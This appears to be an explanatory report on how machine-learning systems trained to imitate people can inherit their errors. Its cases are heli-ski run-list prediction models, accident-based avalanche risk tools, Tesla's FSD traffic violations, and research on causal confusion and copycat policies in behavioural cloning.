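The researchers used the 15,111 GPS tracks to find which part of each run the guides use, not as demonstrations of how to ski. They then measured the terrain within 20 metres of the tracks. On the 65 busiest runs they kept only the most conservative line, because guides said they consider that line when coding a run. The terrain inputs include steepness, forest cover and the size of the areas where avalanches could start. Avalanche simulations provided estimates of how hard the snow would hit and how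 deeply it could bury someone.

Other inputs describe recent snowfall, wind, avalanches seen in the past few days and the guides' own hazard ratings. Practical inputs include the length of the flight and the quality of the skiing. The models also receive the run's code from the day before.

The models predict one of five outcomes: a run stays green, stays red, stays black, opens or closes. "Closing" means a change from green to red or black, and "opening" means the reverse. The researchers left out a yellow code for conditionally open runs because Galena rarely uses it. About 59% of the codes stayed green, 18% stayed red and 12% stayed black, so only 11% changed.

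Sykes and colleagues compared three types of model. The first was a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors influence which others, with probabilities estimated from the data. Roger Atkins, a long-time Galena guide and co-author of the paper, helped decide which factors to connect. The second was a random forest, which predicts the outcome by majority vote among 500 decision trees, each trained on a different random sample. The third used gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers gave extra weight to errors on the rarer outcomes when training both tree models.

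The researchers trained each model on 70% of the codes and tested it on the other 30%, but do not state how they divided the data. The mix of outcomes in the Bayesian network's test set is almost identical to that in the full data, which suggests that they split the codes at random rather than setting aside whole winters for testing. A random split would put about 134 of a typical morning's 192 codes in the training set and the other 58 in the test set. A model could then identify a morning by its combination of snowfall, snow depth and hazard ratings, and use what it had learned about the other runs that day. It would not have seen any codes from the same morning when tested on a new winter, so it might do worse.

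### Comparing the models with yesterday's list

The simplest alternative to these models is a rule that repeats yesterday's code regardless of weather and terrain. Sykes and colleagues do not report its accuracy, so the figures for it in the table below were calculated for this report from the confusion matrices in their appendix, which count how often each prediction coincided with each actual outcome. In the test set for the boosted trees, 18,421 of 20,898 codes were unchanged from the day before, so the rule would be right 88.1% of the time.

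| Model | Inputs | Agreement with guides | Repeating yesterday's code, same test set | Closings caught | Openings caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 23 | 84.6% | 89.2% | 27.8% | 24.4% |
| Random forest | 42 | 91.9% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 50.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 58 | 93.3% | 88.1% | 72.0% | 56.8% |

The Bayesian network agreed with the guides less often than the simple rule would have, because it predicted 771 changes correctly but got 2,036 unchanged codes wrong. The boosted trees predicted 1,597 changes correctly and got 529 unchanged codes wrong, so they made 43% fewer errors than the rule. The improvement looks much larger against the paper's own benchmark, which always predicts that a run stays green and is right about 57% of the time.

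The guides also start from the previous day's list, so giving it to the models is reasonable, but a policy that copies previous actions can carry its own errors forward when it acts alone. In these tests, the models always received the guides' true code from the day before. A model acting alone would receive its own earlier code, so if it missed a closing on Monday, the run could look safely open on Tuesday.

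Overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a model predicts closings, because they make up only 6% of the test codes. A model that missed every closing and got everything else right would agree with the guides 94.0% of the time, more often than the best of the three models did. Closings are also likely to cluster, since heavy snowfall in the previous 24 hours was their strongest predictor after the previous day's code. Many of the missed closings could therefore fall on the same few stormy mornings.

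In the researchers' tests, making a model more cautious could lower its overall agreement with the guides. Without the extra weight on rare outcomes, the random forest agreed with the guides slightly more often, at 92.7%, but caught only 55.4% of closings. For the Bayesian network, the researchers tried predicting a change whenever its probability reached 25%, even if another outcome was more likely. This raised the share of closings caught from 27.8% to 40.5% but lowered overall agreement to 81.7%.

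The most dangerous error is to predict that a run will be available when the guides close it. A model that predicts black for such a run is also wrong, but the run stays unavailable. The boosted trees made the dangerous error for 22% of the 1,251 closing runs, predicting that 236 would stay green and another 40 would open. (A run that was green yesterday can't open today, so some changes from black to red apparently also count as closings.) The random forest made it for 19%, although it did worse on every accuracy measure in the paper. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it shows how a model can improve on the reported measures without making fewer of the most dangerous errors.

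On a morning with 192 codes, the boosted trees would on average mark as open five or six runs that the guides had not opened, and mark as closed about six that the guides had opened. Not all of the extra openings would be dangerous, because guides close some runs for reasons unrelated to avalanches and may close others too readily.

### What the models could inherit

All these figures measure agreement with the guides. If the guides wrongly open a run and a model does the same, that counts as a success. Sykes and colleagues acknowledge that the codes can contain "errors, biases, and inconsistencies, as well as potentially undesirable practices". They consider it difficult, if not impossible, to establish whether the decisions were correct. Accidents at a single lodge are too rare to show this. Avalanches kill about one person per 100,000 skier-days in this industry, and all of Canada's operations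 together provide only slightly more than 100,000 skier-days each winter.

A mistaken belief could enter a model through its inputs. If the guides overlook a weak layer in the snow and rate the hazard moderate when it is high, the models receive the same rating and will tend to classify as open the runs that the guides usually open at that level. The researchers hope that such tools can offer an independent perspective, but in this case the models' output would depend on the guides' mistaken rating. The models could more easily detect when a team departs from its own habits, such as by opening a run it normally keeps closed at that rating.

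The tree models also receive the team's "strategic mindset", a summary of its approach for the day, such as "stepping out" or "stepping back". It was the second most important input to the random forest. If a run of good days made the guides overconfident, their stated mindset could carry that overconfidence into the model's predictions the same morning. Sykes and colleagues told a referee that they included it to find the upper limit of predictive accuracy. That makes sense for predicting guides' decisions, but a tool for questioning those decisions might work better without it.

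The model may also have inherited a willingness to accept more danger for better skiing. Skiing quality, meaning how enjoyable the terrain is rather than the state of the snow that day, ranked 17th of the random forest's 42 inputs, while access ranked 8th and flight distance 9th. The ranking shows only that skiing quality helped prediction, not that guides opened good runs more readily. Researchers could test this by raising skiing quality while holding the other inputs, including hazard and terrain, fixed and checking whether the predicted chance of opening rises.

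Even a clear rise would have more than one explanation. Sterchi and colleagues point out that guides ski the attractive runs more often and so know the snow there better. They found that the odds of a run being open were about 32 times as high if guides had skied it in the previous week, after allowing for the hazard rating and the run's code the day before. A run that otherwise had a 20% chance of being open would then have a chance of almost 90%. Fresh observations are a good reason to open a run, but familiarity, one of McCammon's heuristic traps, could produce the same pattern.

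The models lacked some of the guides' best evidence. A referee noted that helicopter-ski companies often send a team to check runs that are close to opening. Sykes and colleagues confirmed that Galena does this, but had no reliable record of when. A run that opens after such a check can look the same in the data as one that stays closed for lack of a check. This may partly explain why even the best model identified only 56.8% of openings. It could also lead a model to open unchecked runs, a risk the guides had not taken.

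One-off mistakes should largely average out over nearly 49,000 training codes, but a habit the team followed for seven winters would appear in them thousands of times.

The designers of the Bayesian network had some control over which influences it could use. They left out skiing quality and connected the decision mainly to hazard, terrain and yesterday's code. Sykes and colleagues suggest that such a network might give more desirable predictions than the tree models, even though it is less accurate. But its probabilities still come from the guides' past codes, so its structure would not remove a general tendency to open too many runs at a given hazard level. The structure is also partly based on one guide's view of the process, which may be incomplete. The guide did not think the direction a slope faces was important, but including it improved the tree models considerably.

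Sykes and colleagues also worry that guides who saw the predictions before their meeting might accept them without much discussion. They suggest showing the map of predicted codes afterwards, to highlight runs where the team's decision differs from its past practice. The order would also matter for later training, because if the predictions influenced the codes and engineers retrained the model on those codes, old habits would start to look like new agreement among the guides.

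### Using accidents as well as tracks

Another way to build such a tool is to estimate danger from accidents, rather than from experts' decisions. Skitourenguru, a website that rates thousands of ski tours in the Alps every day, takes this approach. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, had what McCammon's study lacked, which was records of tours without accidents. They combined 784 Swiss avalanche accidents with GPS tracks from 7,355 tours over 14 winters and defined risk as

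accidents / (accidents + accident-free use)

The tracks cover only a small sample of all tours, so the method gives relative risks, not the actual chance of an accident. From low to considerable danger, risk rose about fourfold with each step on the forecast's danger scale.

Including the tracks also changed some established advice. Under an older planning method, avoiding slopes that face the northern half of the compass was taken to cut risk to a third. Winkler and colleagues found that north-facing slopes were only about 1.7 times as risky as south-facing ones. They believe earlier methods overestimated the difference because those methods did not account for how often people ski north-facing slopes.

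Degraeuwe, Schmudlach and colleagues (2024), in *Improving avalanche risk assessment for backcountry ski tours*, developed SLABS, a newer method for the website, from 1,250 accidents and 57,800 kilometres of tracks. It estimates relative risk from steepness, the forecast danger level, elevation and the direction the slope faces. They judged each method by the share of past accidents it would have prevented and the share of recorded travel it would have ruled out. Touring only on low-danger days would have avoided about 95% of accidents, but only about a quarter of tours take place on such days.

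In avalanche terrain, skiers who stayed off everything that SLABS rates as elevated or high risk would have avoided 83% of accidents and given up 20% of travel. With the Graphical Reduction Method, a common Swiss planning aid, they would have avoided 87% of accidents but given up 29% of travel. At equal levels of accident prevention, skiers using SLABS would always have given up less travel. The comparison somewhat favours SLABS, because Degraeuwe and colleagues tested it on the same data they used to fit it.

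Accident data provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of a slope. If guides or skiers routinely underestimate the danger of some kind of terrain, a model that copies them will treat it as acceptable. In a model based on accidents and tracks, that terrain should show more accidents for the distance travelled. SLABS also separates the estimate of danger from the decision about how much danger to accept. Its designers chose limits that would have prevented 60% and 80% of past accidents, and anyone who wants more caution can change them. In the Galena models, the same codes reflect both the guides' estimates of danger and their willingness to accept it.

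Human choices still affect the accident-based estimates. If skiers choose safer lines on dangerous days, those days will look less dangerous than they are. Winkler and colleagues found that people changed their behaviour only slightly with the forecast, but could not measure how much this affected their results. People who share their tracks may also differ from those who do not.

SLABS also lacks information that a guide would use on the spot, such as cracking snow or tracks already on the slope. Degraeuwe and colleagues think a slope with many tracks is probably safer than their method indicates, but they cannot say by how much. Tracks may therefore be some evidence of safety, even if people can trust them too much.

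In January 2026 the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention (BFU), a partner of Skitourenguru, announced that a German Alpine Club study had found the tool reliable. According to the BFU's *Lawinengefahr abseits der Piste*, the study compared Skitourenguru's ratings with those of mountain guides, so guides' judgement was again the standard. The announcement includes no figures.

An accident-based estimate could give Galena a check that does not depend on the guides' own hazard ratings. But the Swiss figures come from people touring under their own power in different mountains, and Winkler and colleagues expect some of the values to be specific to Switzerland. Canadian operations would need to pool their accident records and tracks over many winters to produce a Canadian estimate.

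## Driving systems trained on human drivers

Traffic law gives researchers at least a partial standard for judging drivers, whereas nobody could establish whether the Galena guides had opened the right runs. A car that drives through a 30 km/h zone at 44 km/h is speeding, whatever its training data contained. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, is a useful case because it learned from recordings of people driving, and people often break traffic rules. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. Drivers, regulators and campaigners have all found FSD breaking traffic law, but it is harder to establish whether it learned to do so from people.

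### From written rules to graded clips

Earlier versions of Tesla's FSD relied on hand-written rules. In 2023 Teslarati, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, reported that version 12 would replace thousands of lines of code with a neural network trained on billions of video frames. Musk demonstrated the new version in Palo Alto that year. According to InsideEVs, he said that the car had no code for stopping at stop signs or leaving room for cyclists, and that it had learned by mimicking human drivers on video.

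Stop signs are a difficult test for this method because most drivers roll through them instead of stopping, as Isaacson notes. Teslarati reported that US regulators were studying whether self-driving cars should be allowed to do the same. In 2022, Tesla recalled an earlier feature that rolled through some stop signs. Engineers had deliberately programmed it to do this, so it is not evidence of a habit learned from people.

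Shroff told Isaacson that Tesla trained its system only on situations that people had handled well, as graded by human labellers. In *Article 39*, its evidence to European regulators, Tesla writes that the network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". Tesla also employs trained drivers to record examples, which it calls "golden manual" data. These drivers have driven about two million miles in Europe.

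Grading removes a common habit only if graders reject nearly every clip that shows it. Suppose 90% of drivers roll through a stop sign, and graders keep every full stop but reject nine in ten rolls. Out of 1,000 clips, 90 rolls and 100 full stops remain, so 47% of the training clips still show a roll. If graders let through only one roll in a hundred, the share would be about 8%.

Speed also varies continuously, so a network could learn a speed between a full stop and a roll. If half the demonstrations were full stops and half were rolls at 8 km/h, a network that predicted the average would cross the line at 4 km/h, which is still a violation, although no driver did that. A network that predicts several possible paths, with a probability for each, can avoid this averaging.

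The clips do not show why a driver rolled through. One driver may have misjudged the danger, while another had a clear view of a side street that the cameras did not capture. A grader who sees only that nothing went wrong could rate both as good driving.

Accounts from Tesla labelling staff suggest that the grading was not always strict about the law. Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former staff in 2024, and they described instructions to ignore certain signs, including bans on U-turns, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. One former worker thought the aim was a car that drives "like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". If this is accurate, managers deliberately let the network learn some violations.

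Reuters later interviewed nine other former labellers and a former engineer, in an investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. Labellers in Utah marked good and bad driving in videos from cars using FSD. Reviewing the system's own driving helps with situations that human drivers seldom get into, much as DAgger does by asking an expert about the states a policy has reached. But this kind of review does not correct behaviour that the reviewers tolerate. Five of the former employees said that the clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority.

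### The US investigations

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA (2025) listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the investigation was still active, as were three others into Tesla's driver-assistance systems.

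The incidents are mostly of two types. In the first, cars ran red lights, and six of these cases ended in crashes. In the second, cars entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. These numbers come from complaints, crash reports and the press, so nobody can calculate a rate from them or compare them with how often human drivers do the same.

The incidents do not look much like ordinary human driving. At least some of the cars that ran a red light had first come to a complete stop, and people seldom stop, wait and then drive off while the light is still red. Several of the incidents happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. If the network had learned a general tendency to run red lights, the incidents should be spread over many intersections. An error in reading the signals at the Joppa intersection is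 more likely, and some drivers complained that the car had displayed the wrong colour.

Speeding is a better candidate for an inherited habit, because so many people do it. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, and lists no crashes and four incidents, three of them from videos on social media (NHTSA, 2026). It has not yet opened an investigation. It has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

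These taxis have no driver to choose a faster driving mode, although Tesla could choose one for the whole fleet. The cars may also fail to recognize when the lower limit applies. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that during a 100-day trial in Australia, FSD had trouble with speed limits that apply only at certain times, such as those in school zones. The test car also weaved from side to side almost every time it approached a small local bridge. The researcher found some of its mistakes surprising because an experienced driver would not make them.

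### A test in Brussels

The most detailed independent evidence on speeding comes from Belgium. johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse*, published by a non-profit group in September 2026, reports a test of FSD on streets where pedestrians and cyclists are supposed to be well protected. In the Brussels region, the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested. It averaged 44 km/h in those cases, and drove even faster when traffic flowed freely. The report cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h.

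The car also exceeded the 20 km/h limit in 42% of the residential zones examined. On cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists, it repeatedly tried to overtake them. Yet the testers found it generally careful and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, and it often gave way when it should. A network that had learned to take risks in general would probably not behave like this around people on foot. But many human drivers stop for pedestrians at a crossing and then speed on the next stretch of road, so the courtesy does not rule out a habit of speeding.

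Woodard (2026) jokes in the headline of *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* that the system resembles human drivers because it overtakes bicycles, exceeds speed limits and misidentifies road signs. Since the system misidentifies signs, perception errors may explain the speeding and overtaking better than inherited human risk-taking does.

In the great majority of the 30 km/h zones, the car displayed the wrong limit to its driver. In many cases it first recognised the 30 sign correctly and then displayed 50. The car's average speed of 44 km/h was well above the legal limit but below the displayed one, so on average it may have been keeping to an incorrect limit.

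According to the Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30*, the general speed limit in the city is 30 km/h, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads. Software that defaults to 50 km/h when it has not detected a recent sign would therefore be wrong on most streets. Zone signs make this error more likely because they stand at the entrance to a zone and apply until the driver leaves it. The published findings are consistent with such an error but do not establish where in the software it arises.

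The attempts to overtake cyclists may also come from training on roads with different rules. Swedish and Finnish officials point out that Tesla's training data are heavily weighted towards California (newmobility.news, *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads (update)*, 2026). On an ordinary Californian street, overtaking a cyclist with enough room is legal and often sensible. A network that learned this from careful drivers would break the law on a Belgian cycle street if it did not recognise the street as one. Removing impatient drivers from the training data would not correct this mistake.

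Tesla reports much more favourable results from its own European tests. It says FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 in "living streets", where pedestrians have priority, on fixed routes in six cities that did not include Brussels. But a test counted as passed unless the safety driver judged it necessary to take over, so the car could pass even if the driver let it go slightly too fast. The Belgian group instead compared the car's speed with the legal limit.

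The car failed 191 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or about 7%, the second-highest failure rate of the 24 types of test. Tesla does not give the reasons for these failures, so it is unclear how often the car rolled through. A safety driver who is used to rolling through stop signs might also have let some rolling stops pass.

### Why a car might speed

A car may speed for several reasons, including a learned habit, a wrong speed limit in its system, or a fast driving mode selected by the occupant. One former labeller told Reuters that after Tesla introduced a mode called "Mad Max", cars regularly exceeded limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour. The mode could explain this speeding even if the network had not learned to speed against its designers' wishes.

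The car may also be following the traffic around it. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit when this suits the surrounding traffic. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" to learn that the system could exceed posted limits, according to newmobility.news. A car that copies nearby drivers would speed when they do, even if everyone in its training data had obeyed the limit.

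To support the request, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen moments when its European test cars were above the detected limit and at least one other vehicle was nearby. After it removed slow traffic, 680 remained, and in all but 12 the car was travelling no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. Because Tesla selected only these moments, the analysis cannot show how often FSD speeds or what it does on an empty road. Tesla also describes the feature as a correction for limits that the system has detected incorrectly, so some of these cars may not have been speeding.

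| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Habit learned from recorded drivers | The car speeds on an empty road with the correct limit on display, mostly on the kinds of road where those drivers sped |
| Wrong limit | Speeding largely stops once the software has the correct limit |
| Driving mode | Speed rises and falls with the mode on the same road |
| Following traffic | Speeding stops when no other vehicles are near |

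Several of these could be true at once, and some overlap. For example, Tesla could build a fast mode by training it on clips of fast drivers. The occupant would then choose which drivers the car imitates, so the speeding would be both a setting and a learned behavior.

Comparing the car with local drivers would help, but only if the comparison is made street by street. Suppose most people speed on nine of ten wide streets and two of ten narrow ones, for a total of 11. A car whose speed limits are wrong on a random 11 of the 20 streets could also speed on 11, but it would speed about as often on narrow streets as on wide ones, while a car that had learned the local habit would speed mostly on wide ones.

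Local drivers may also be the wrong comparison for the network. If it learned mainly from Californians, its speed on a street in Brussels might match theirs on a similar-looking road. Researchers would therefore need drivers' speeds from the places where Tesla collected its training clips, and would need to know which clips passed the grading.

Tesla has much of the data needed to compare how often FSD and human drivers exceed the speed limit on the same roads. In 2025, its manually driven cars with active safety features, such as automatic braking, covered about 25 billion miles in North America, and cars using FSD on its current hardware covered about 1.9 billion. But Tesla says it cannot yet break down fleet data directly by traffic density, weather or time of day, so for now a fully matched comparison would need a smaller study.

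The Dutch vehicle authority (RDW), which granted FSD its provisional European approval, made a similar comparison for a different purpose, between test cars using the system and recent Teslas without it. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* also mentions more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself. Comparing speeding in the two groups when the correct limit is displayed and no other cars are nearby would directly address whether FSD inherits human risk-taking.

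The clearest test, which only Tesla could easily run, would be to train two copies of the network, one on all the graded clips and the other on only those in which the driver doesn't speed. If both copies used the same cameras, maps and driving mode, any difference in speeding would come from the speeding clips.

### Reinforcement learning and crash records

Imitation does not have to be the only source of what a driving network learns. Researchers at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, explored a combination in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Lu, Fu and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and added reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out actions in simulation and receives rewards or penalties. In simplified form, training made the following sum as large as possible:

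expected reward + λ × log-likelihood of the recorded human actions

The second term is the objective of behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. The reward penalised collisions and leaving the road. Imitation alone did well in easy situations with plenty of human examples. In the most difficult situations, the combined method reduced failures by more than 38%.

Penalties can help teach a policy what to do just before a collision, which careful drivers seldom demonstrate in the recordings. But they discourage only what the designers choose to penalise. If a policy rolls through a stop sign in simulation without hitting anything, a collision penalty does not discourage it, and the imitation term still rewards it for doing what people do. A speeding penalty would also fail to prevent speeding if the software had the wrong limit.

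Waymo also publishes comparisons between the crash rates of its driverless cars and those of human drivers. Reuters described its method as more rigorous than Tesla's, because Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same markets and adjusts for road type.

Even a careful comparison of this kind cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Waymo maps each area in detail before it launches there, and its cars differ from Tesla's in other ways too. A computer also does not get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone, which could prevent many crashes even if the policy had learned some people's habit of rolling through stop signs. Crash rates are also a poor measure of such habits, because most rolling stops and speeding do not lead to a collision.

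Tesla reports fewer crashes with FSD than with human drivers, but its comparison is weaker. Company leaders claimed last year that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own crashes in which airbags deployed with a national count that included much milder ones. A former NHTSA statistician did a like-for-like analysis for Reuters and found a factor of about three. That figure does not show that FSD is three times safer, because Tesla's cars are much newer than average, drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and attentive drivers can prevent crashes it would have caused.

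The figures on smoothness are more informative about imitation. Tesla reports 83–95% less harsh acceleration and 55–75% less hard cornering with FSD than with people driving Teslas that have active safety features. Part of the difference may come from people using FSD on easier journeys, but the difference also resembles the clean-up effect in the early flight autopilots, which flew more smoothly than the pilots they had learned from. Harsh manoeuvres vary between drivers and from moment to moment, so both averaging and grading should reduce them. Speeding is so common that averaging would preserve it, and according to the labellers, the people in charge of correcting it had other priorities.

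## Causal confusion: when the learner copies the wrong reason

A policy can drive badly even if everyone in its training data drove well. One cause is causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. In these recordings, a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered.

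Both networks predict the drivers' actions well, but on the road, only the one with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other has learned to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. In the recordings, this rule failed only at the instant a driver began to brake, but in use it fails completely because the light cannot come on until the network brakes. The car would seem indifferent to pedestrians, although the drivers it learned from stopped for all of them.

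### Why extra information can hurt

More inputs usually help a network predict, and they do here too, but some of the patterns behind those predictions hold only while the demonstrator is in control. In the recordings, the brake light was on because a driver had just seen a pedestrian, but once the policy is driving, the light depends on what the policy just did. Testing the network on more recordings of the same drivers doesn't expose the problem, because the light and the braking still occur together there.

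De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were computer programs trained by reinforcement learning. In one version of each task, the learner's input included the demonstrator's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. In the other version, random noise replaced the number, or the screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

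Policies that didn't receive the previous action as an input approached the demonstrators' scores as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that did needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but scored lower when it played.

Human demonstrations give the same result. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people playing 15 Atari games and trained policies on the recordings by behavioral cloning, with and without the previous action shown on the screen. The policies scored lower in all 15 games when the previous action was shown, with a median drop of about a quarter. The score fell from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert but hardly changed in Freeway.

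De Haan and colleagues also report results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that received the car's recent path predicted held-out recordings better than one without it. But it covered only about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Both policies learned from the same kind of demonstrations, so the extra collisions are not evidence that the demonstrators drove worse.

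### Searching for the real causes

Recordings alone may not show which inputs caused the demonstrator's choices. In the hill-climbing task, the two inputs that drove those choices carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about them. The previous action had no influence but carried 0.65 bits. A learner that kept only the two inputs most strongly correlated with the choices would therefore have kept the previous action and dropped a real cause.

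The remedy that de Haan and colleagues proposed begins with a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs. Let X be the list of inputs, and let G be a list of ones and zeros that marks which of them to use. The network computes

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so that an input marked with a zero disappears. G changes at random during training, and the network learns a policy for every subset. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, which makes eight for the hill-climbing task. For Pong, the researchers first compressed the screen into 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion.

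They then intervened to find the right subset of inputs. In one method, they tried different subsets, recorded the total reward for each run and favoured the inputs that went with high rewards. In the other, they asked the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the policies disagreed most. The first method found the right inputs within tens of runs in the hill-climbing and hopping tasks. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the symbol. Asking the demonstrator helped in the two simpler tasks but not in the Atari games.

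Trial runs work well in a simulator, but they would be a poor way to find out why a skiing policy is dangerous, because accidents are too rare to show up in tens of attempts.

### Repeating the last action

Engineers often give a driving network several recent camera frames so it can estimate how fast other cars are moving. Those frames also reveal the driver's previous action, and the policy can learn to repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and argues that it accounts for many reported cases of causal confusion. For example, a driver at a red light brakes until the light turns green and then accelerates. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the driver at every step except the switch from braking to accelerating. When the policy drives by itself, it never switches,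 so it stays stopped after the light turns green.

To look for such copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine in six simulated robot-control tasks. In all six, the cloned policies' actions were easier to predict than the demonstrators'. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was about 39 times larger for the demonstrator than for the clone. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to perform worse, and some simulated half-cheetahs never started moving.

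Their remedy needs only the original recordings. A second network is trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, while the policy is trained to prevent this. Some information about the previous action is useful, because people often have good reason to continue what they are doing. The second network therefore also receives the current action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that it does not need to predict the current one. This improved performance across a variety of tasks.

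A copycat policy, which repeats the previous decision, could easily be mistaken for a stubborn skier. Suppose a group on a five-hour ski tour decides every ten minutes whether to go on or head back. It goes on 20 times, then heads back for the last ten decisions. A policy that starts by going on and then copies the group's previous decision each time agrees with the group on 29 of the 30. Acting alone, it would copy its own previous decision and never turn back. This would look like McCammon's consistency trap, in which people stick to an earlier decision, even though the skiers it learned from turned back when they should have. The Galena run-list models, which receive the previous day's code, could make a similar mistake if they acted alone.

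The same flaw can also make a policy too passive, as in the green light example. Whether copying is dangerous depends on which action the policy keeps repeating.

### The covariate-shift objection

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that these failures happen but deny that causal inference is the problem. A confounder, which influences both a supposed cause and its effect, misleads an analyst who has no record of it. But in the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the learner's data contained every relevant variable. Ordinary cloning would therefore learn the right response, given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the demonstrator's rule.

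Spencer and colleagues instead blame limited data or an unsuitable network, and say feedback makes the problem worse. A policy that brakes by mistake is likely to keep braking if its own braking is among its next inputs. They consider this a form of covariate shift, since the policy's mistakes lead it into situations that are rare in the recordings.

The fix then depends on how hard the task is. If the network can represent the demonstrator's rule, more data and better training are enough. If it can't, but the demonstrations include at least a few examples of every situation the policy will reach, engineers can run the policy in a simulator to see where it goes, then give the matching examples more weight in training. Somebody has to show the policy what to do only if it reaches situations that no demonstrator visited.

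Spencer and colleagues cloned demonstrators in seven standard control tasks, using 25 demonstrations for each. The clones mostly scored close to the demonstrators. A simulated walker, for instance, scored 5,349 against the demonstrator's 5,496. The team also repeated experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. But they stress that these tasks are so easy that they don't reproduce the compounding errors engineers see in real driving, so the good scores are little guide to how cloning would perform in cars.

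More recent robot experiments support their emphasis on data. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to enter a seven-digit code, which required tracking how many buttons it had pressed. They added a training goal that rewarded the network for representing this number. The network then identified the number more accurately in unseen demonstrations, but during the policy's own attempts, its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the demonstrations contained too few mistakes and recoveries, and that a better training goal could not make up for this.

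They had more success with a policy that receives only a few key moments from the past, such as when it pressed a button. A vision-language model selects these moments. Attempts that differ only in unimportant details then give the policy similar inputs, so the demonstrations cover more of the situations it will encounter. On real robots, its success rate was 70% higher than that of the best alternative.

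How to fix the policy depends on how this dispute is resolved. Enough recordings in which drivers brake while the indicator light is broken would teach the network to ignore it. But Spencer and colleagues concede that if the demonstrator acts on something the learner cannot observe at all, the policy will do badly even with unlimited data.

### Newer remedies and what they preserve

Several newer methods also record what the demonstrator was paying attention to. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used an eye tracker while people played or drove. They penalised the network when the most active parts of its image representation did not match where the person had looked, but they used the gaze data only in training, so the finished policy needs no eye tracker.

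On average, this raised Atari scores by 13.0% over plain cloning in the ordinary games and by 27.1% when the previous action was shown on the screen. In the driving simulator CARLA, the gains were 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. The paper's headline figure of 179% compares the method's gain with those of rival methods. The method only partly fixed the problem. In 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained policy with the misleading symbol still scored below plain cloning without it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading cue lies in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the picture.

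Another approach is to have people point out what matters. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot learning from demonstrations to fetch a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. In their method, people stick small markers on the relevant objects and name them aloud while demonstrating. Software blanks out the rest of each image for training, and another network then learns to extract the same features from the full image.

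Ten people tried this in a study where a robot had to put a cup under a coffee machine. With equal teaching time, the new method succeeded in more than 77% of tests and plain cloning in about 40%, although cloning had slightly more demonstrations. The robot failed to pick up the cup in 15% of tests with the new method and 48% with cloning. The study tested only nine object arrangements, with three training runs for each method.

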